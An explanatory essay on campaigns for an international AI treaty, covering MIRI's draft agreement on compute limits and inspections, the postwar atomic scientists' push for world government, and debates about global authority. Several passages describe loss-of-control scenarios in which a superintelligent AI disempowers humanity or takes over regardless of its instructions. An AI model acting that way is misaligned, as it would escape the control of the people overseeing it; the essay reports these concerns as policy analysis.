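# Campaigning for an International AI Treaty: Why People Hold Back, and How Washington and Beijing Are Lobbied

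## What are campaigners asking for, and why of the United States and China?

An international AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states to limit or supervise the development of the most powerful AI systems. Most of its advocates are thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it, and no treaty yet restricts them. Campaigners disagree about how strict the limits should be. Some would settle for an emergency line between governments, while others want work on more capable AI to stop, possibly for decades.

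Most of these demands stem from a fear of loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. The fear starts with how developers make AI. They use an automated training process, rather than line-by-line instructions, to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can yet tell from the weights what the system will do in a situation unlike its training. Unexpected behaviour may be a nuisance in a chatbot, but if a system plans better than people do, they might not get a second chance to correct it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that such a system could disempower humanity either deliberately, to stop people from building rivals to it, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

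Experts differ widely on how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction once AI outperforms people at every task; the rest put it lower. Some of the people building AI share the worry. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council ...*). Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both asked governments for safeguards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that such worries were no reason to pause development or set up new global governance.

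### From a hotline to a world government

The weakest demand is for a hotline. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing proposes that American and Chinese agencies name AI emergency contact points. Xiao explains that a government that sees a foreign AI system misfire may mistake the accident for an attack and have little time to find out otherwise. A state that joins remains free to build whatever it likes, but it gives up some secrecy about its own accidents when it most wants to keep them quiet. Later in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

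Red lines would restrict a state more, because they forbid specific capabilities or uses outright. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants Washington and Beijing to set them for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, theft of AI models and use by non-state actors. The nearest precedent dates from 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, this was still the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries in mid-2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither president made his restraint conditional on the other's, and that each thought restraint was wise regardless.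 They consider Triolo's red lines too ambitious for now and propose that technical experts exchange testing methods until some trust returns.

One proposal is an agency that would inspect data centres. Altman and two other OpenAI founders suggested one for superintelligence in 2023, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Belfield (2024) developed the idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency would write common safety standards, spread the benefits of AI, and check on companies and states. At first it would do little more than compare what companies publish with what they promised. Later it would monitor chips remotely, and eventually it would send auditors. Member states would give up secrecy about their largest computing sites and some freedom to set their own safety rules. They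 could still build advanced AI, which Belfield wants the agency to promote as well as police. Under a companion agreement, only countries with a certified regime could import the best chips.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that software is intangible, unlike uranium, and that governments do not agree on the danger as they did in the 1950s. Belfield answers the first objection by arguing that training would be hard to hide, since by 2030 a single large run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Belfield concedes that this holds only as long as progress depends on giant data centres. The second objection is harder to answer. Belfield sees broad agreement among governments that AI could threaten national security, but admits that scientists have reached no consensus and hopes that official testing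 of new models will supply the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes further, judging that no single global body could do the job and predicting a patchwork of overlapping institutions.

Under a moratorium treaty, the states would halt one kind of AI development until stated conditions are met. Each party would therefore give up the technology itself, along with any wealth or military advantage it might have brought. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is a moratorium treaty.

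World government would go further, creating a global authority that can make and enforce law over states, with or without a monopoly of force. The actual proposals for one come from the nuclear age, when a number of atomic scientists called for a world government to control the bomb. A state that joined would give up final authority and have to obey laws it had voted against, on subjects it had not chosen. A government that signs a treaty consents only to particular obligations, remains sovereign in other matters and can usually leave.

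### The agreement MIRI drafted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group in Berkeley, California. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the full text of a proposed agreement to prevent this, with a commentary on each article.

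Parties would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow anyone else to develop it on their territory. The drafters define superintelligence, for legal purposes, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no one knows how much further progress would produce such a system, they set the limit on development well short of it. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

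| Computation used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve; approved techniques only |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the ceiling would allow, and by Belfield's figure OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took twenty times as much. People could go on using existing models, many of which anyone can download, but developers could not improve them much.

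The limit on chips follows from the limit on training. Governments would have to monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, a cluster of that size performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it would reach the lower training threshold of 10²² FLOP in a week and the upper threshold of 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold quite easily, but crossing the upper one would take years.

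Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the permitted 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that once required 10²⁶. So the draft would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. The drafters admit that banning research is normally a bad idea but say they see no alternative here.

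Much of the text covers verification, or how each party checks that the others keep the agreement. Within 120 days each government would find its large chip clusters and gather them in declared sites, where private owners could keep them and use them for permitted work. Inspectors would install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check whether the operators had described them truthfully. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and interview researchers who used to do the forbidden kind of work, and whistleblowers could claim asylum.

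A weakness of this agreement is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. An inspector who suspected a hidden site could demand entry within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's executive council approved by consensus, and the council would at first consist of those two countries. The drafters rely instead on espionage. Both governments would keep running their own intelligence operations, and the technical body that administers the agreement would pass them everything it collected. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, would have a council of fifteen approve such inspections by majority vote. That would close the gap by removing each country's veto, which neither would give up gladly.

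Enforcement would begin with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any party could sabotage a dangerous project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacking party would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and it could not annex territory. The other parties would agree beforehand not to retaliate.

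States that stayed out would be subject to the same measures as members, including possible bombing. Members would also generally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. The main incentive to join is that members could keep using AI chips under supervision.

The agreement would still be a treaty rather than a world government. It covers one technology, national authorities enforce it at home, the coalition has no army, and the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still risk attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Smaller members would also have to accept amendments that the council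 adopts without their vote. To them, and to countries that never signed, the agreement would seem more like a law imposed from above than it would to the United States or China.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks: useful AI that nobody builds, the loss of the American lead, secrets exposed to inspectors, losses on financial markets, and some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these because they think even a 10% chance of extinction far exceeds the risk any other industry may impose on the public. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who expects a short pause to be enough to make the technology safe, has little reason to accept these drawbacks. Scher and colleagues also wrote their draft with the AI of 2025 in mind. They warn that once a trained model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models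 as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive.

### Why begin with two countries

The drafters reason that a halt has to cover every country, because whoever carries on will eventually overtake whoever stops. They think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

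Both figures are rough. They come from a comparison of different countries' models in 2025, and they measure how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stopped. The drafters don't estimate how long anyone would then need to reach superintelligence. The first gap may have narrowed since 2025. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock in 2026 at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the leading American models. If the gap has narrowed, an American halt on its own would gain even less time, and the case for bringing in China is stronger.

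The two countries also matter because most frontier AI is developed there, so no agreement could work without both. Many critics hold that their rivalry makes any treaty impossible. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign today, but they expect that if both did, nearly all other states would follow, partly because few governments could comfortably defy Washington and Beijing at once. A joint coalition could also offer other states security and supervised access to AI chips, and impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

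Chips would give the coalition a good deal of leverage. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, a single Taiwanese company makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. But Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cooperate, and China is building its own supply chain. Taiwan's status is another difficulty, though the drafters suggest it could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

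The history of the NPT only partly supports their expectation. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it to do so. That might be a fair result for nuclear weapons, but the drafters think a single holdout could be fatal with superintelligence, so they insist on the right to use force. The draft has no special provision for countries that already have nuclear weapons, which would be harder to threaten with air strikes.

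Advocates also disagree about whether the weaker demands help. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with a joint declaration by the two presidents and secure lines between officials, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and only later sets binding limits. They present this as one possible route but don't recommend it. A note to the sister version advises against taking smaller steps first, arguing that the situation is already out of control.

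The people who press these demands, or have to respond to them, fall into five main groups:

- Campaign groups, such as ControlAI and PauseAI, try to win over the public and politicians.
- Research institutes draft the proposals and criticise them. MIRI is one, and so is the Brookings Institution in Washington, which published MacCarthy and Schonander's case for modest talks.
- Diplomatic convenors bring rival governments and experts together. Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a light "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk" in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).
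- AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, ask governments for safeguards while they build the systems in question.
- Legislators would have to write any treaty into national law, as the US Congress did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998.

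## What happened when atomic scientists called for world government?

Between 1945 and about 1951, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned for a world authority over the technology, telling Americans that nations must give up some or all of their sovereignty or face destruction. They spoke openly, had great prestige, and helped change American law. Some of their ideas went into the plan that the United States took to the United Nations (UN) in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. By the early 1950s, supporters of world government had to defend themselves against charges of disloyalty.

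### How the scientists organised

The movement began inside the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that made the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of its Chicago scientists, led by James Franck, warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control less likely. A month later, 70 project scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard against using the bomb. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York then began forming associations, which joined together that November in what soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

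Its members publicly warned that other countries would soon make their own bombs and that no defence against them was possible. Early in 1946 they published *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others. Nobel laureates wrote about half of the essays, according to the magazine Inkstick. The book sold more than 100,000 copies, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. A nine-minute film with the same title followed in October. The film-makers showed the ruins of Hiroshima, asked the audience to picture the same blast over an American city, and ended with an appeal for nations to unite under the UN.

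Some of the money for this work came through the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired from May 1946. The committee had eight trustees and set out to raise $1 million for public education.

### World government, or control of the bomb alone?

People who used the slogan "one world or none" disagreed about what it required. Einstein wanted a world government, a federation with its own laws that could stop any country from waging war. He thought the bomb had only made an old problem more urgent. "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable," he said in November 1945. He argued that any big war would eventually become nuclear, so an agreement limited to bombs would leave the cause in place. In October 1945, Senator J. William Fulbright and the novelist Thomas Mann had joined him in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World".

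Most of the early movement shared Einstein's ultimate aim of world government, according to Wittner, but many doubted there was time for it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote for the Chicago group that the arms race would bring an acute danger of war before anyone could set up a world government, so control of atomic energy had to come first. Outside experts mostly took a similar view. Soon after the war, researchers at Columbia University questioned 50 or 60 of them for a magazine. Nearly all favoured world government as a final objective, but none wanted to set it up at once without going through the UN. Only 11% thought it could come within five years, according to Yoder's *The United World Federalists*.

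Einstein distrusted the gradual approach to world government. He argued that while Americans took small steps, they would keep the bomb secret without convincing those who lacked it that they had good reasons for doing so.

Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was somewhere in between. He described the American plan of 1946 as a world government for atomic energy and nothing else. Daley Planet (2012), written by an advocate of world government, likewise argues that the plan stopped far short of world government but went far beyond the status quo. MIRI's draft AI agreement also falls between the two.

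### The fight in Congress

The scientists' clearest success was domestic. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted in the War Department, to put atomic energy under a part-time commission that could include serving military officers. People who broke its secrecy rules would risk long prison sentences. May's committee held one day of hearings and tried to end them there. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, all senior advisers on the bomb, endorsed the bill. Younger scientists at the project sites thought it would keep research under military control and make open discussion impossible.

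Many of them went to Washington and opened a small office, though few had political experience. They taught senators and reporters some nuclear physics, testified when a committee would hear them, and supplied churches, unions and civic groups with material through a sister body, the National Committee on Atomic Information. President Harry Truman withdrew his support from the May-Johnson bill. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill that kept military officers off the proposed commission. Early in 1946 Senator Arthur Vandenberg tried to give a military board the right to review the commission's work, but after a public outcry he settled for a liaison committee with weaker powers.

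Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created an Atomic Energy Commission with five full-time civilian members, as the scientists had asked. But Congress added secrecy rules that were in some ways harsher than those in the bill the scientists had defeated. A person who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty, and the FBI had to investigate anyone who would work with such data. When the hunt for disloyal employees began in earnest the next year, the government already had files on many of the movement's members.

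The scientists had advantages in this fight that they lacked abroad. Lawmakers needed someone to explain the physics, and a majority in Congress could settle the matter without Soviet agreement.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to work out how an international body could control atomic energy. The board's chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Oppenheimer supplied most of the board's technical ideas. The State Department published their work in March as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

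The consultants started with uranium. Oppenheimer believed control had to rest on something other than secrecy, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in a passage quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Other countries would learn the physics, but nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, which was to let each country run its own mines and reactors and send inspectors to check them. They reasoned that most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what the owners intended.

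The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should own the mines and run every plant that handled dangerous amounts of nuclear material. Countries could still do harmless work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. This would make inspection much simpler. If inspectors found a uranium mine or a large reactor that the Authority did not own, its existence would be a violation, whatever the owner said it was for.

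The consultants proposed no punishments. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and have plants of their own within reach. They would have time to prepare before the offender could build bombs.

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, thought this too weak. In the version he presented to the UN on 14 June 1946, the Authority would still own or manage all dangerous activities, and its inspectors would have free access to every country. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape. On this point he went further than MIRI's main draft, which lets the United States and China keep their vetoes. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only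 once the whole system was working, including the punishments.

The order of these steps was a serious problem for Moscow, which had no bomb yet. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium, open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still held a small stock of bombs and knew how to make more. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards, with the veto intact. The Americans would then have had to disarm on a promise they could not check. In July, with the talks under way, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

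Soviet leaders also knew that they could expect to lose most votes at the UN, where the United States had many more friends. Yoder recounts that in 1948 the editor of the *Christian Century*, an American magazine, argued that without the Soviet veto, a majority friendly to Washington might one day authorise an atomic attack on Russia. On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. Talks dragged on until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

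Historians dispute whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a better offer. David Painter, Melvyn Leffler and others have questioned whether the Baruch Plan was a genuine attempt at cooperation. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was hopeful at first but later complained that Congress insisted on clauses it knew the Russians would reject. But the milder Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would also have put foreign managers and inspectors inside the Soviet Union, and Stalin was building a bomb as fast as he could throughout the talks. Baruch's clauses on punishment probably made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but it is much less clear that he would have accepted the plan without them.

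Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing new technologies. They conclude that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, but that some of that support may be tenuous or cynical. The Baruch Plan still has admirers, including the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI.

### What the public thought

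Many Americans told pollsters that they would accept world government. The National Opinion Research Center, then at the University of Denver, collected the main results in *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947). In August 1946 Gallup asked whether the UN "should be strengthened to make it a world government", one "with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States". Of those polled, 54% said yes, 24% said no and 22% were undecided.

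Other questions produced very different answers:

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1946 | Making the UN a world government that controls all armed forces | 54% for, 24% against |
| Roper, August 1946 | Replacing the US army and navy with a share in a world police force, if every other country did the same | 52% willing, 33% unwilling |
| NORC, September 1946 | A UN able to stop every country making atomic bombs, or staying ahead with more and better American ones | 67% for the UN, 28% for staying ahead |
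| Roper, March 1947 | Starting plans for a world government, relying on the UN as it was, or making separate alliances | 17% for world government |

The drop from 54% to 17% mostly reflects the wording of the questions. Gallup offered a plain yes or no and tied the idea to the UN, which was new and popular. Roper asked whether America should "go a step further and start plans for a world government", and let respondents choose to keep working through the existing UN instead. Relations with Russia had also worsened in the seven months between the polls, but that alone could hardly explain so large a drop. NORC concluded that the public had not consistently approved of genuine world government.

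Support also depended on what people thought they would lose. In the spring of 1946, 56% of Americans favoured a UN law against making atomic bombs, even if the United States had to destroy its own stock. Only 39% would accept UN inspection if it meant other countries would learn how the United States made its bombs.

Eberhart (1947) reported longer interviews from the summer of 1946, and the results were even less encouraging for the scientists. A third of Americans could not say what the UN was for. The rest overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of them thought the proposal meant handing the secret to foreigners. Many of the same people expected other countries to have the bomb fairly soon but did not see that this made the secret less worth keeping.

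Half of those asked said they were not worried about the bomb. Few of them thought it was harmless, but they said that they could do nothing about it, or that worrying was a job for the government and the scientists. The FAS had persuaded most people that the bomb was terrible, but not that they were responsible for dealing with it.

### Why the movement declined

The campaign for world government nevertheless grew for several years after the Soviet refusal. In February 1947 five groups merged to form the United World Federalists, with about 18,000 members. By 1949 the organisation had 45,000 members in 720 local chapters. Yoder also records that sixteen state legislatures had passed resolutions in favour of world government by 1948, and that Connecticut voters endorsed it that autumn by 130,548 to 11,467. In 1949, 22 senators and more than 100 representatives sponsored a resolution to make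 a world federation the goal of American foreign policy.

By 1951 membership had slipped to about 40,000, and five years later it was 17,000.

In *The politics of world federation*, the historian Joseph Baratta says the federalists failed mainly because the Cold War had arrived by 1947. Wittner thinks it made even limited steps impossible. This explains well why the federalists got no agreement. No American campaign could have overcome Stalin's refusal, and Soviet spokesmen were as hostile to world government as to the Baruch Plan. Moscow radio called Cord Meyer, the federalists' first president, "the fig leaf of American imperialism". The Cold War explains less well why the federalists' membership held up until about 1950 and then collapsed.

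Anti-communist suspicion fits the later date better. In 1950 witnesses from veterans' and patriotic societies told a Senate committee that the United World Federalists were subversive, and state legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions. Two years later another Senate committee approved a ban on funds for any organisation that promoted "one world government or world citizenship". The federalists spent much of their energy proving their loyalty. They announced that they barred communists from membership, and in 1951 they agreed to support a partial federation if the Soviet Union would not join, an idea they had earlier rejected outright. Meyer left that year for a job at the CIA.

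Nobody can measure the effect of the accusations precisely, because the Soviet bomb and the Korean War came at nearly the same time. *The Context for UNA-USA Programs and Activities* (Elmendorf and Sun, 2015) reports that when Gallup asked almost the same question about a UN world government in 1955, 40% still said yes and 42% said no. Support had dropped by about a quarter since 1946, while the federalists had lost about three-fifths of their members since 1949. Some of those who left may have been tired of paying dues to a losing cause, but the larger drop in membership is what one would expect if people had become warier of joining than of answering a pollster.

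The pressure on the scientists began earlier. Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in March 1947, which made government scientists afraid of being taken for communists, according to a Pace University summary of work by Wittner and Milton Katz. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee on the Atomic Energy Act, one of the weakest links in atomic security. Condon kept his post for the time being, but other scientists could see that political work might get them into similar trouble.

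The scientists were also divided. The Emergency Committee came to support world government as the talks at the UN failed, while the *Bulletin* stayed more neutral. By the end of 1948 the committee had concluded that educating the public would take too long to be an emergency task. In January 1950 its vice-chairman, Harold Urey, publicly said that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb, which Einstein opposed. When the committee broke up in 1951, Einstein wanted its remaining money to go to the Quakers, whom he thought more faithful to the cause, but it went to the *Bulletin*.

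Later writers disagree about why the federalists failed. Yoder blames their timidity. They had called world government the only alternative to mass suicide, then settled for supporting the UN and the containment of communism. Norman Cousins, who led them from 1952, also came to think that the movement "was strongest when its message was purest". But the federalists weakened their message while opponents were attacking it, so the dilution may have been a symptom of decline as much as a cause. John Spanier, a scholar of international relations, thought the federalists never had a chance, because people won't obey a world government's laws without a worldwide consensus. If Spanier was right, greater boldness would have made little difference.

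Historians also disagree about the effects of fear. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), Paul Boyer argued that the scientists' frightening descriptions of atomic war may have backfired. Once international control had failed, people who feared the bomb could just as easily conclude that America needed more bombs. Wittner views the campaigners more favorably. He credits the manifesto that Russell and Einstein issued in 1955 with helping to set off the mass protests of the following years and, through them, the first significant nuclear arms control agreements. Those agreements, such as the partial test ban of 1963, restricted particular activities and left national sovereignty intact.

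## Why do advocates of AI control avoid the words "world government"?

Einstein and the United World Federalists asked for world government by name. Most people who want limits on AI today ask for a treaty and avoid the phrase. Some of them think a world government would be bad, possibly as bad as the danger it was supposed to prevent. Others might accept one, or have no opinion, but expect that mentioning it would end the conversation. A person can have both concerns, and it is hard to tell from the outside which one explains why they avoid the phrase. Using a different term is enough for someone worried only about the phrase, but someone who fears world government itself still has to ask how much power a treaty would hand over.

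### Why a global authority might be dangerous

Immanuel Kant held something like both views. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that rival states were better than a single power that had absorbed the rest, because laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He thought a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He still thought a world republic was right in theory, but he expected states to refuse it, so he proposed a voluntary league with no power to coerce its members. MIRI's draft AI agreement goes well beyond such a league, because it allows parties to bomb data centres.

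The economist Bryan Caplan worries that a modern universal despotism might last, though Kant expected such a regime to collapse. A world government would have no foreign army to fear, whereas Nazi Germany lost a war to other countries. Its subjects would also have no freer country to flee to or compare with their own, as Soviet citizens did when they learned that people in the West lived better. New technology might then remove the remaining ways such a regime could end.

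In a book chapter he quoted on the economics blog Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years. He found it particularly frightening that exaggerated fears of doomsday might lead to such a government by persuading people to unite the world, when "unification itself is the greater threat".

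The 5% figure is hard to use in an argument about AI. It factors in the chance that nobody ever sets up a world government, so the risk would be higher if one were set up. Caplan was also weighing tyranny against dangers he thought tiny. In the same post he doubted that any of the book's catastrophes, including AI but not nuclear war, threatened his readers more than air travel did. A reader who gives AI a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone could accept all his reasoning about tyranny and still want a global authority.

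Even a well-meaning world government would have faults. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has published the argument that people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape them by moving elsewhere. Voters who know little about national politics would know even less about global politics.

Some people who worry about AI also worry about lasting global tyranny. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that has long encouraged work on AI safety, covers this risk in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, citing Caplan. So at least some advocates are probably sincerely reluctant to ask for a world government.

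### Why some technologies might require one

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes the opposing case. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks this was luck. Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. If a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, any science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept such common materials out of people's hands.

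His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this state, governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group that plans something terrible, and states have no reliable way to cooperate when their security is at stake. There are also so many people and governments with different motives that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

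The remedy depends on who can use the technology. If individuals can, each state would need to police its own people closely enough to intercept every attempt to use it. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. If the danger comes from states, for instance because whoever strikes first wins, domestic policing does not help and the world needs strong global governance. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create such a situation. A global institution could ban the weapon and inspect every country as intrusively as necessary, or keep its own nuclear arsenal to deter cheats.

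Some technologies would require both remedies. A country that refused to monitor its citizens would then endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy.

Bostrom accepts much of what Caplan fears. He writes that if a bad enough ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh this risk, and he says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

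Caplan and Bostrom disagree mainly about the alternative to world government. Caplan thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He argues that countries that did nothing in particular about poverty often grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. Bostrom would reply that inaction has worked because no one has yet invented a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. History cannot settle this, since a civilization destroyed by such a technology could not look back on it. A person's view of world government therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they think the technology is, and AI experts disagree widely about that.

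### A world government by accident

Both arguments assume that people would create a world government deliberately. The research group Forethought has published a note about how one could arise without anyone planning it, though it describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The note concerns the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

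If the developers can control their AGI, they must decide whom it should obey. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough, the project could soon have superintelligence while everyone else is far behind. The project might automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Sharing power would then be the board's choice, since nobody could force it to.

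This would happen only if progress were fast, lasted long enough, and stayed inside one project. Forethought says nobody knows whether it would. One reader of the note objected that humans would not stay in charge for long, because an AI that powerful would effectively have taken over, whatever instructions it had.

Forethought thinks a company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its home government could seize it first. Forethought would prefer a project run by several democracies. If each leader had a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and four leaders had to conspire to take over the project, the chance that all four would want to would be 0.2⁴, or about 0.16%. That calculation treats the leaders as independent, but authoritarian movements often spread from country to country, so the real risk is probably a good deal higher.

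The arrangement would be temporary, with a renegotiation date set in advance. Countries would have votes roughly in proportion to their size, but the numbers would be fixed so that no country could gain power by rapidly adding digital citizens. Forethought would not include every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up that much power. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Countries left out would receive a share of the benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty, since otherwise they might attack the project or steal the technology.

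This complicates the argument from tyranny, because if Forethought is right, refusing all international control would not necessarily prevent a world government. The first project to succeed might become one, and its board would be accountable to hardly anyone. A campaigner could therefore defend a moratorium as a way to avoid world government. But the note also raises a problem for campaigners, because a coalition of democracies would leave out China, whose consent a treaty most needs, and give it a strong reason to race.

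### How opponents use the label

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*; Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). In American politics, "globalist" is a hostile term for someone who supposedly puts international institutions ahead of the nation. Trump added that the people now predicting that AI would kill everyone had earlier said the same of global warming, and had given the world 12 years. Borenstein points out that the UN report Trump was referring to gave 12 years until warming passed 1.5°C and did not predict that everyone would die.

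Other leaders' proposals that week fell far short of a world government. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted more safeguards and "responsible pacing". Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures. In the passages these reports quote, Trump did not say which of these proposals he meant by "globalist scheme". He was apparently not condemning every agreement between governments, because his administration agreed with China later that month on a channel for AI incidents.

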